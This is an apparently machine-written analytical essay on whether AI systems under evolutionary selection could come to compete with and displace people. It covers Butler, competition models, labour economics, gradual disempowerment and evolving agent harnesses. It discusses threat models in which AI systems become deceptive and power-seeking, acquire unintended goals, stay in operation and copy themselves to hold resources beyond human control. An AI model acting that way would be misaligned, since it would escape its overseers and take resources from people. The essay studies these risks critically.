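# Could machines built to serve people come to compete with them? What the evolutionary analogy suggests

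## The question and the ideas it needs

The evolutionary analogy for machines is the idea that machines change over time much as living species do: designs vary, some multiply, and others die out. Several writers have warned that this process could end in machines that compete with the people who built them. The idea goes back at least to the English writer Samuel Butler, who read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand, in 1860 or 1861 according to Jones (1912). The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. The idea now has a following among people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Hendrycks (2023) gave it a full modern treatment in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that competition among companies and armed forces will produce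 AI systems that deceive people and gather power.

### Butler's machines

Butler compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of his day, and observed that machines had developed from one to the other much faster than animals and plants change. He concluded that a "mechanical kingdom" had sprung up after the mineral, vegetable and animal ones. He wrote that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things, and he thought that the handy watch might one day drive the bulky clock to extinction.

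Butler based his forecast on that speed. People were giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, so he thought they were making their own successors. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler presented this as a fairly comfortable prospect. He reasoned that people treat their horses and dogs kindly because the animals are useful, and machines would still need people to build, fuel and repair them. That dependence would last until machines could reproduce without help, and he remarked that people would like nothing better than to see two steam engines produce young. He then reversed himself and called for the destruction of every machine, adding that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

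In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that he rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel, which came out in March 1872. Its narrator visits a country whose people wrecked most of their machinery centuries ago, after a learned treatise frightened them. The treatise's author answers objections that the letter had mostly passed over. Some opponents say that machines cannot breed. He replies that red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that it reproduces, and people may help machines reproduce as the bee helps the clover. Other opponents say that machines survive only by serving people and must therefore remain servants. He grants that they survive this way, but argues that anyone who refuses a better machine falls behind those who adopt it. People therefore end up struggling on the machines' behalf, and "the servant glides by imperceptible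 approaches into the master". A rival writer in the novel denies that machines are a separate race and calls them extra limbs of the human body, so that a spade is a lengthened forearm. He loses the argument, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

It is hard to tell how serious Butler was. Some reviewers thought the chapters mocked Darwin. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, Butler denied this and called the theory that machines will supplant people "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had developed it for fun, then used it to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler. He admired Darwin and was trying to reassure him, so he may have overstated his innocence. Still, he presented his own argument as an example of bad reasoning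 by analogy, which is a good reason to check whether the analogy holds at each step.

Natural selection makes more common whatever leaves more copies in its current surroundings, and that can mean losing abilities as well as gaining them. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes over many generations, and tapeworms, which absorb food their hosts have digested, have no gut. Biologists reject the picture in Butler's early version of the analogy, where evolution climbs from mineral to vegetable to animal to machine, and future machines are free of envy, greed and sin and surpass people in power and self-control. If selection does act on machines, it does not follow that they will become wiser or nobler, or even more powerful unless power helps them multiply.

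### Selection, fitness and breeding

A population changes by natural selection when variants with some heritable traits leave more copies than others. Suppose a few bacteria in a patient carry a gene that protects them from an antibiotic. The drug kills most of the rest, while the protected ones keep dividing and pass the gene to their descendants. After some days nearly all the bacteria are resistant, although no single bacterium has changed and none was trying to make this happen.

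The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents in those differences; Hendrycks says "retention") and differential fitness (the differences affect how many offspring individuals have). Where all three hold, natural selection in the minimal sense follows. None of these conditions requires genes or cells. *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a paper on whether a similar process occurs among nerve cells, says that a Darwinian process requires only replicating units, hereditary variation and selection, whatever the material. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) puts it more plainly: some information must be able to make copies of itself, and something must introduce differences that help or hinder further copying.

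Fitness here has little to do with health or strength. It is the rate at which a variant multiplies or persists, relative to others in its population. A small calculation shows how much a modest difference can do. Let *p* be the share of the population that belongs to variant A, and let A leave *a* copies per round while every other variant leaves *b*. After one round A's share is

*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

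The ratio of A to the rest therefore grows by the factor *a*/*b* every round. If A starts as 1% of the population and leaves 10% more copies than the others, it exceeds half the population in the 49th round. With human generations of 25 years, that takes about 1,200 years. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters, rather than the time they take, and imagines AI systems running through many generations in minutes.

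When biologists say that selection "favours" a trait, they mean only this arithmetic. Selection is blind when no foresighted agent chooses which variants multiply. In breeding, or artificial selection, people choose by their own criteria. A farmer keeps the calves of the cow that gives the most milk, and over generations the herd gives more milk. Darwin started from this kind of breeding, as Open Forum recounts, and coined "natural selection" for the similar process in nature, where no breeder chooses. In his letter, Butler likened the growth of machines to natural selection, but the test he named was usefulness to people, which is closer to a breeder's test.

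The same contrast runs through the current discussion of AI. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Farming has a related pair of terms. A creature is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Domesticated animals, such as bulls, can still be dangerous.

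The later discussion also depends on the idea of a lineage, a line of systems in which each takes over much of its design, weights or behaviour from earlier ones. Dogs form lineages by birth, but Butler's watches descend from thirteenth-century clocks only in the sense that watchmakers kept most of what clockmakers had worked out.

### How people build and multiply AI systems

Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. Engineers set up a procedure called training to find these weights. The computer starts with random weights, runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the target. It works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the next example. For a language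 model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the example is a stretch of text and the target is the next word or piece of a word. Developers choose the network's layout, the training text and the measure of error, but not the individual weights, and researchers can so far understand only parts of what a trained network has learned.

Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that starts from a model's existing weights. Developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, or let it try many answers and adjust its weights to favour the kinds that human raters or automatic tests score highly. Different developers can turn the same weights into a tutor, a programmer's assistant and a companion for lonely people. This makes fine-tuning a large and deliberate source of variation.

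Copying is the easy part, because a model's finished weights are a file. A company can run thousands of identical copies at once, and if a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them, alter them and pass the result on. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, observes that the reproduction of AI devices requires only moving algorithms from a parent's device to the one assigned to its offspring. A copy of a fine-tuned model also inherits everything its training added, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his muscles. A release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where a co-author of *Evolvable AI* works, lists this inheritance of acquired traits among the ways evolving AI would differ from organisms. It adds that such AI could improve by design, without waiting for random mutations.

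A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that carries out some of that text as commands, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message. The program feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command, and this loop can continue for many steps without a person watching. Since a model's weights are files and training is done by running code, an agent with enough access could in principle help copy or alter AI systems, including systems like itself.

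Finally, models go out of use when a developer releases a successor that performs better or costs less, customers switch to it, and the developer eventually shuts the old model down. The successor often starts from new random weights, but its developer usually reuses much of the old model's layout, code, training text and method, and sometimes trains it on text that the old model wrote. In the future that Hendrycks sketches, corporations with less capable designs also copy more capable ones. A model can therefore leave copies in a strict sense, as identical files running today, and in a loose sense, as features that reappear in later models.

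### Two analogies that are easy to confuse

Writers who compare AI with evolution may have either of two comparisons in mind, and they do not always say which.

In the population analogy, whole AI systems vary and multiply. Companies, users and perhaps other programs determine which ones spread. A generation is a release, or a round of copying and modification. Butler and Hendrycks both use this analogy, and Hendrycks writes that evolutionary forces will influence which AIs "succeed and are copied and which fade into obscurity". The question is what sort of system becomes common.

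The training analogy concerns how a single system is made. Training corresponds to evolution, the score to fitness, and the finished network to the organism. Evolution shaped our ancestors according to how many surviving offspring they left, yet few people try to have as many children as possible. They want sweet food, sex and company, which went along with having offspring in the past. The desire for sex became common because it led to offspring, but people with contraception now often have sex without having children. Similarly, training might produce a network with an aim its maker never had, one that went along with a high score during training but no longer does afterwards. This analogy therefore raises a different question, about what a system will pursue after training.

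Comparing learning to evolution has some theoretical support. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's tower of ways to "generate and test", or produce variants and keep what works. Darwinian evolution is the lowest floor, and learning from rewards is the next one up. But evolution works on many variants at once, most of which leave no descendants, while ordinary training keeps one network and adjusts its weights in a calculated direction.

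Either analogy can hold without the other. If a laboratory trained one system, never copied it and never built another, selection would have no population to work on, but the system might still end up with an aim that nobody intended. Selection can also work on things that have no aims. Viruses spread and adapt without wanting anything, and computer programs might too. So evidence that trained networks pick up odd goals is not evidence that AI systems are undergoing natural selection, and we can learn little about what goes on inside models from the fact that a market rewards some over others.

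### The argument in five premises

The argument that machines will come to compete with people, and win, belongs mainly to the population analogy. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. **Selection acts on AI systems.** They differ from one another, later ones take over features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others because of those features.
2. **Selection favours selfish behaviour.** "Selfish" has a behavioural sense here: a system is selfish if it increases its own propagation at the expense of others, whether or not anything is intended. Hendrycks argues that AI systems which behave in this way will tend to outdo the more considerate ones.
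3. **Human choice does not cancel this.** People decide which systems to build, buy and switch off, but their decisions do not, or will not for long, keep selfish systems from spreading. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, dispute the point with the philosopher Maarten Boudry in the journal *PNAS*.
4. **Selfish and capable machines compete for what people need.** Competition, in the ecologist's sense, is an interaction in which each party reduces what the other can obtain of a limited resource. Candidates include electricity, land and paid work.
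5. **The better competitor displaces the other.** The roboticist Hans Moravec drew this lesson from species that met superior competitors.

The first three premises concern what machines will become, and the last two concern what will then happen between machines and people. Someone can accept much of the argument without accepting all of it. In Butler's letter, machines develop under a kind of selection and become supreme, but people live on as well-kept domestic animals because the machines still depend on them. Hendrycks warns mainly that humanity could lose control of its future, which could happen while people were still alive.

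Premise 4 could also be true without selection. Training could leave a system with an aim that clashes with what people want, as in the training analogy, even if no population of systems ever evolved. A person could also give a machine such an aim. And a machine with a harmless aim might still have use for instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, which help with almost any other goal. If rival goals can arise in these ways, the last two premises could still matter even if the first three fail.

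## What competing with a machine would mean, and whether the weaker side is displaced

The last two premises, on competition and displacement, depend on what competition means. In everyday speech, a machine competes with people if it does something better than they do. Chess programs compete with grandmasters in this sense, since they beat every living one, but they have not left grandmasters with less to live on.

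### What counts as competition

Competitors often leave less for each other simply by using up a resource that both need, which ecologists call exploitation. Two neighboring oaks, for example, draw water from the same soil without acting on each other directly. In interference, one competitor keeps another away from the resource, as when a hummingbird chases rivals off a patch of flowers. Both kinds of competition require the resource to be scarce. Deer don't compete for air, because there is more than enough.

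Two populations can compete simply because they can do the same work, if someone else allocates resources according to how well they do it. Tractors and plough horses use different fuel, but both meet the farmer's demand for pulling. A farmer who can plough a field with horses has less reason to buy a tractor. If he buys the tractor, some horses lose their work, and with it the feed and stabling that farmers gave them in return. Tractors and horses therefore compete as populations, even though tractors have no goals and the horses may prefer not to work.

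Suppose a firm installs payroll software and dismisses its payroll clerk. The money that paid the clerk's salary now goes to the firm's owners, the company that sold the software, and perhaps customers through lower prices, but not to the software itself. These people are the clerk's rivals, and they use the software to manage without the clerk. Much of what looks like people losing to machines is people using machines to compete with other people.

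An AI agent with a budget for computing power comes closer to competing with people on its own account. Data centres have a finite number of chips, so a university laboratory cannot use the ones the agent has rented, and if many agents bid, the price rises for everybody. Using up a shared resource in this way is exploitation, while flooding the booking system with false requests to keep other customers out would be interference. If the agent works for a bank that pays the bills and can cancel the rental at any time, the laboratory is still competing with the bank. The agent becomes a competitor in its own right if it keeps the resource, for example by spending its earnings on running more copies of itself when nobody can stop it or collect the proceeds.

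So it matters who ends up with the resource and who can stop the machine. Neither depends on how intelligent the machine is. The definition also doesn't depend on how a machine might acquire a goal that led it to hold on to resources.

### A model of two competitors

Ecologists often start from a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out in the 1920s and early 1930s. Imagine an island with *N*₁ people and *N*₂ machines. *K*₁ is the number of people the island could support if it had no machines, and *K*₂ is the number of machines it could support if it had no people. The growth rates of the two populations when there is plenty of room are *r*₁ and *r*₂. Finally, *a*₁₂ is the effect of one machine on people, measured in persons. If *a*₁₂ is 0.5, two machines use up as much of what people need as one more person would. The effect of one person on machines is *a*₂₁. The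 populations then change at the rates

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ (1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ (1 − (*N*₂ + *a*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂).

The bracketed terms measure how much room is left. The human population grows as long as *N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂ is below *K*₁ and shrinks when it is above.

To find out who survives, imagine a handful of people arriving on an island already full of machines. The machines number *K*₂ and take up *a*₁₂*K*₂ persons' worth of room, so the newcomers can multiply only if *a*₁₂*K*₂ is less than *K*₁. By the same reasoning, a few machines can multiply on an island full of people only if *a*₂₁*K*₁ is less than *K*₂. If both conditions hold, each side can recover whenever it becomes rare, and the two coexist. The number of people then settles at

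*N*₁ = (*K*₁ − *a*₁₂*K*₂) / (1 − *a*₁₂*a*₂₁),

and swapping the subscripts gives the number of machines. If only one side can recover from rarity, it displaces the other completely. If neither can, the side with a big enough head start wins.

Here are three examples in which the island could support 100 people (*K*₁ = 100):

| *K*₂ | *a*₁₂ | *a*₂₁ | Room machines can take from people (*a*₁₂*K*₂) | Room people can take from machines (*a*₂₁*K*₁) | Outcome |
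|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Both persist, at about 67 each |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 120 | 50 | People die out |
| 1000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 200 | 50 | People die out |

When both effects are 0.5, the island ends up with about 133 inhabitants, more than it could hold of either kind alone, because people and machines live partly on different things. If *a*₁₂ rises to 1.2, a machine takes more from people than another person would, and people disappear, an outcome called competitive exclusion. *No evidence for niche competition* gives the classic form of the principle, that species with identical niches cannot coexist indefinitely. A niche is roughly the way a species makes its living.

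In the last row, each machine has only a fifth of the effect on people that another person would have, and a person hinders machines more than a machine hinders people. People still die out, because there are so many machines. With *a*₁₂ at 0.2, people would survive only if the island could support fewer than 500 machines. So a competitor does not need to live on the same things as those it displaces. Machines don't eat, but people could still go short of food if there were enough machines and their owners covered farmland with solar panels to run them.

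The growth rates do not appear in the conditions for coexistence or exclusion. Faster growth brings the result sooner, but it can change who survives only if the result depends on a head start.

The model leaves out property, trade and law, which are most of what people would rely on. In a real country, a person with the title to a field keeps it even if a machine could use it better, as long as the courts uphold the title. People can also sell things to the machines' owners, so they may gain from the machines' growth. Machines might improve farming and so raise *K*₁. *K*₂ depends on human decisions, since people build the power stations and grant the planning permission. Anyone who put numbers for real AI systems into these equations would be guessing. But the model does show that the better competitor can fail to displace the other side, and that displacement can happen even when the overlap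 is small.

### Whether species survive better competitors

Moravec wrote in *Robot* (1999) that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a much wider audience when he quoted it with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Moravec's example was South America, which the sea once cut off from North America. He described it as a continent of marsupials, with pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, he wrote, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems eliminated almost all of the southern ones within a few thousand years.

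He expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up their prices until people could no longer afford to live. As on the island with 1,000 machines, the other side becomes so large that its incidental demands leave people too little, even though nobody sets out to harm them.

The result in South America was indeed lopsided. *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents, reports that more than half of the continent's present-day mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only a tenth of North America's have southern ancestry. But Moravec's account of this result has not held up well.

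His timing is off. The earliest known southern migrants, ground sloths, reached North America about nine million years ago, well before the isthmus was complete. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, date the whole exchange of land mammals from about ten million years ago to the late Pleistocene, the period that ended with the last ice age. They analysed nearly 20,000 fossil finds to see whether the imbalance arose because northern animals migrated more readily, because they split into more new kinds after they arrived, or because the southern natives died out faster.

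Migration rates were nearly the same in both directions, and immigrants to South America did not diversify significantly faster than immigrants to North America. But extinction rates among the natives differed. In the Pliocene, from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, native genera went extinct at a rate of about 0.32 per million years in South America and 0.18 in North America. The number of native genera fell by 52% in the south and 25% in the north between the late Miocene, the preceding period, and the Pliocene. The southern decline left fewer animals to move north.

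Moravec's account would predict the higher extinction among the natives, so it matters whether competition was the cause. On the Pampas of Argentina, 37% of genera disappeared around 3.3 million years ago, just after a meteorite struck the region and at about the time the climate became cooler and drier. The sparassodonts, predators closely related to marsupials, had seemed the best example of natives losing to northern competitors. But Carrillo and colleagues cite analyses of timing and ecology that do not support this, and conclude that the sparassodonts' extinction left a gap which northern carnivores later filled. *No evidence for niche competition* also reports no evidence that competitors defeated the South American sabre-tooth. For the native hoofed mammals, which were not marsupials, Carrillo and colleagues find predation a more plausible cause than competition, because these animals,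 unlike the northern deer and camels, had not evolved alongside cats and dogs.

Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the old story of less competitive southern mammals was oversimplified. In *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, a summary for general readers, he calls the reason for their disappearance an open question. Competition may well have played some part. But an unexplained extinction that took millions of years is weak evidence for a law that superior competitors nearly always win, and even weaker evidence that they win quickly. And if we call the northern mammals superior because they survived, the law is true by definition and we can't use it to predict anything about robots.

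Species that people have carried to new places give a better test, because biologists can often see what happened. Davis (2003) reviewed theory and data on such introductions in *Biotic Globalization* and concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction among long-term residents. He considered habitat loss and interactions between levels of the food chain, such as predation, much more dangerous. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines later examined all the documented vertebrate extinctions that researchers had linked to invaders. According to The New York Times (2008), they attributed four-fifths of them to predators such as foxes, cats and rats, and found little sign that competition causes extinctions. Sax explained, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor may do better than a native species in meadows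 but worse in marshes, so the native species can survive in the marshes.

Some biologists find this too comforting. Critics of Sax told The New York Times that people are now moving species very fast while also stressing ecosystems in other ways. Ricciardi (2007) similarly argues that invasions now happen several orders of magnitude faster than prehistoric ones and affect every region at once, so ancient interchanges give limited insight into how modern invasions combine with other pressures. A species can also lose badly without going extinct. The red squirrel survives in Britain, but the American grey squirrel has replaced it in most of England.

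The most troubling item on Davis's list, when applied to machines, is habitat loss. A farmer who ploughs up a prairie does not want the seeds and insects that the prairie birds eat, and ecologists would not count him as an introduced competitor, but he leaves the birds less of a limited resource, land. The last row of the table describes this kind of displacement, which is also how people have displaced many other species. The evidence on introduced competitors therefore counts against Moravec's general law, but it does not rule out the particular outcome he feared.

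### Horses, workers and wages

Economists' favourite example of displacement is the horse, which people had put to work for thousands of years. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By 1924 there were fewer than two million. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about three million by 1960.

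The peak in horse numbers came surprisingly late. By 1901, steam engines had been driving mills for more than a century, and railways had long ago taken over long-distance haulage. But goods still had to be carried to and from stations, so railways created work for horses as well as destroying it. Judging by the previous century of mechanisation, someone in 1900 could have expected demand for horses to last. But the petrol engine could then do nearly all the remaining jobs.

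In the early 1980s the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had lost theirs to tractors. The comparison has obvious weaknesses. Horse numbers fell because their owners bred fewer of them and sent many to slaughter. People, unlike horses, can offer much more than muscle power, and they can retrain, vote, and own land or shares in the companies that make the machines. They also spend money, so the economy needs them as customers as well as workers, at least for now.

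Economists' standard reply is that people would still have useful work to do even if a machine were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade when they differ in how much of one thing they give up to make another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can translate 100 letters or design 100 logos, while a person can translate five letters or design one logo. To translate a letter, the machine's owner gives up one logo, but the person gives up only a fifth of a logo. If the person and the owner trade at half a logo per letter, the person can translate five letters in an hour and receive two and a half logos, instead of the one they could have designed in that time. The owner also gains, getting each letter for half a logo instead of a whole one.

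This argument is correct, but it doesn't show whether the person can earn enough to live on. Suppose the machine costs $2 an hour to run, and anyone can rent another one at that price. The machine can then translate a letter for two cents, so nobody will pay a person who translates five letters an hour more than ten cents for an hour's work. Ten cents would buy five logos, so the person is still better off trading than designing logos alone. But ten cents an hour won't buy enough food. Clark makes the same observation about horses. There was always a wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it did not cover their feed.

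The result changes if machine time is scarce. If the same machine could earn $400 an hour on other work, translating five letters would use three minutes of its time, worth $20, and a person could charge up to that amount. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this principle in a model of an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands in the model, wages approach the amount that the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work could earn elsewhere. That amount could be high or low, depending on how much computing the work takes and how valuable the other uses are.

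Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reported this under the theme that most jobs are not important enough to automate, and quoted his remark that much of today's work "may never be automated". But in the same model, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, though wages need not fall. If wages stayed as they are while the economy grew a hundredfold, a labour share of 60% would shrink to 0.6%. People could be as well off as before, but they would be poorly placed to bid against the owners of machines for anything whose supply cannot grow, such as land.

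In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine how the economy might reach that point. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task people can.) They treat work as a collection of tasks that vary in complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. Machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, as railways made cart horses more valuable, and this raises wages. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. If investment in new machinery keeps ahead of automation, wages rise, and they may rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.

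Wages can also fall before automation is complete. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplified version of such a path, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before all tasks are automated. So one could not tell from good employment figures while wages are rising which path an economy is on, just as one could not tell from the number of British horses in 1900 what would happen to them.

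Moravec's prediction assumed a completely free market, and he knew that people do not live in one. He thought governments could use taxes to support people "in high style" on what robots produce, perhaps for a long while. Low wages would then matter much less, but people would depend on governments to keep paying.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would. Economies and states serve ordinary people partly for explicit reasons, since people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. But they think an implicit reason matters more, which is that institutions have always needed people's work. Anyone with a little money in a rich country can buy coffee, because farmers, drivers and baristas all earn something by providing it, and because the customer earned the money through useful work. In the United States, labour receives around 60% of national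 income, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they say rulers made concessions to their populations because they needed taxes and soldiers. A government that wants skilled workers has reason to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has reason to extend political rights. Even autocrats need people to turn up to work. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much depends on this need because we have never seen what governments do without it.

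If AI does the work, people are no longer needed for it. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete companies that keep people in charge of them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted. These changes would reinforce each other, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, and so block laws that might have protected those workers. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power.

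Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher result. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs. This could happen the way Moravec described, with AI systems outcompeting people for land, energy and raw materials and driving up prices. Unlike in ecological competition, people lose their jobs and influence first, then go short of resources because they can no longer defend their claim to them.

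Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments can live on oil revenue without taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, draws this parallel and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on public services and subsidies but give citizens little political power. Citizens there seem relatively rather than absolutely disempowered. Norway also has plenty of oil but remains a democracy with a generous welfare state. However, it was a stable democracy before it found the oil, and the oil companies still need workers. The parallel supports the idea that a government's dependence on its citizens matters, but it also suggests that a country's existing institutions matter a good deal.

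One critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that they would lose control of the economy, because they own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because more computers can be made quickly. Governments could tax away more than half of whatever remained. A small group of owners and officials could end up with nearly all the power, which the critic regards as a serious danger, but people would then be losing to other people. For everyone to lose, including presidents and company heads, the critic thinks the AI systems would have to be misaligned, meaning that they do not reliably pursue what the people they work for want. Without misalignment, the critic doubts that a few dozen powerful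 people with honest and highly capable AI advisers would compete so hard that they all lost control.

The critic guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a personal estimate from notes the critic describes as very rough. But the point about ownership is a good one, and it is easy to miss when thinking about the island, where nobody owns anything. Ownership helps only those who own something, and it relies on the state to protect their property, which again raises the question of why a state would protect people it did not need. Retired people are an encouraging example, since they do little paid work and governments still spend heavily on them, both because they vote and because most workers hope to be old themselves one day. If nobody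 worked, the second reason would disappear, and people's protection would depend largely on their votes.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which is that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All their feedback loops, he writes, make matters worse. He thinks people would react to their own interpretation of what AI was doing to them, possibly long before it had happened, and would organise, resist and split into camps. The course of events could then branch or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

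Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered "not necessarily", because each means of resistance depends on another system under the same pressure. Jedlička is right that this falls short of an account of how people would behave, and horses are no guide here, because they could not foresee that tractors would replace them. But opposition can still fail. The hand-loom weavers of early nineteenth-century England understood what the power loom meant for them, and some of them smashed the machines. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and factories continued to use power looms.

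## Whether natural selection applies to machines

The argument's first premise is that selection acts on AI systems much as it acted on power looms. Power looms spread because mill owners who bought them could undersell those who did not, and each new loom kept most of the design of earlier ones. The premise can be true whether or not the features that spread are bad for people.

### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI

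Hendrycks considers each of Lewontin's three conditions, starting with variation. If a single system went almost overnight from incompetent to nearly omnipotent, there would be no variation for selection to act on. But he expects there to be many systems, as there are today. An army, a manufacturer and a private person want different things from an AI, so each has reason to adapt one to its needs. He adds that a group of different models usually makes more accurate predictions than any one of them, so developers benefit from keeping some variety.

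He sets a low standard for retention, arguing that it requires only some similarity between successive versions, not reproduction. A new system meets this standard if its makers copied an earlier one, learned from it or were influenced by it in any way. Even a model trained from new random weights qualifies, because its developers reuse so much of what worked before. Modern chemistry descends from alchemy in the same sense, although ideas and books do not reproduce as organisms do.

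Differential fitness is the easiest condition to grant, since people will copy, imitate or use some AI systems more than others. Hendrycks notes that a system can gain an advantage by being useful or by merely appearing useful.

Each condition is hard to deny on its own, but natural selection also requires that the feature successors inherit be one that helped the earlier system spread. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* points out that Lewontin's 1970 wording makes this explicit, since it requires parents and offspring to be correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. Suppose a phone maker installs its own chatbot on every phone it sells. The chatbot becomes common, and later versions may keep its chatty style. Chatbots vary, resemble their predecessors and differ in success, but selection has not favoured chattiness here, because the style didn't make the chatbot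 common.

### What the evolving unit is

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated, partly because Microsoft prevented users from removing it. As it became slow and incompatible with many websites, people switched to browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

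Internet Explorer went extinct in the population of browsers, but Microsoft survived comfortably in the population of firms, and Chrome's code spread into a rival company's product. People who talk about the evolution of AI may likewise mean any of several populations, and Lewontin's conditions fit some better than others.

| Unit | Where variants come from | What carries over | How well the conditions fit |
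|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fine-tuning | Nearly every number | Well, until a developer starts again from random weights |
| Prompts (written instructions to a model) | Rewriting by people or by models | Most of the wording | Well, since users copy prompts that work |
| Agent software | Edits to tools and code | Most of the code | Well, even if the weights never change |
| Products | New releases | Design, name and customers | Loosely, through updates and imitation by rivals |
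| Firms | Foundings, mergers and new methods | Staff, data and habits | Weakly, since large AI firms are few and seldom have offspring |

Agent software is a good present-day case. A harness is the program around an agent's language model, including the agent's instructions and tools. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that evolves harnesses at the software company Salesforce without changing the model's weights.

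The procedure picks a promising harness from an archive and uses evidence such as a failed run to make a small edit to its prompts, tools or code. The edited harness then attempts a set of tasks several times, and an automatic checker scores the results. It enters the line of descent only if it improves on its parent's total score without losing more than a small tolerance on tasks the parent could solve. It must also pass further tests before it can have offspring, so that one lucky run does not steer the search. The archive also keeps harnesses that fall short, because one that does worse overall may be the only one that solves a particular task. The procedure can merge such specialists, but it keeps the merged harness only if that harness solves every task its parents solved.

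On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, the evolved harness raised the success rate from 75.5% to 83.2% with the same model. The search had used those same tasks, so some of the gain may have come from tuning the harness to them. In a test without this overlap, a harness evolved on 94 tasks from another collection was tried on 41 new ones. Success rose by 7.3 percentage points to 68.3%, or three more tasks. On a set of web tasks, success rose from 43.5% to 93.0% after evolution on synthetic tasks alone.

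The process that Zhang and colleagues call "natural selection" is closer to breeding, since people chose the tasks and wrote the rule for survival. They say they mean the term literally, because nobody picks the winners by hand. But a farmer who installs a milk meter and a rule for culling cows is still a breeder, even if he never looks at the cows. The harnesses do evolve, because they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but no selection acts on the weights, which do not vary.

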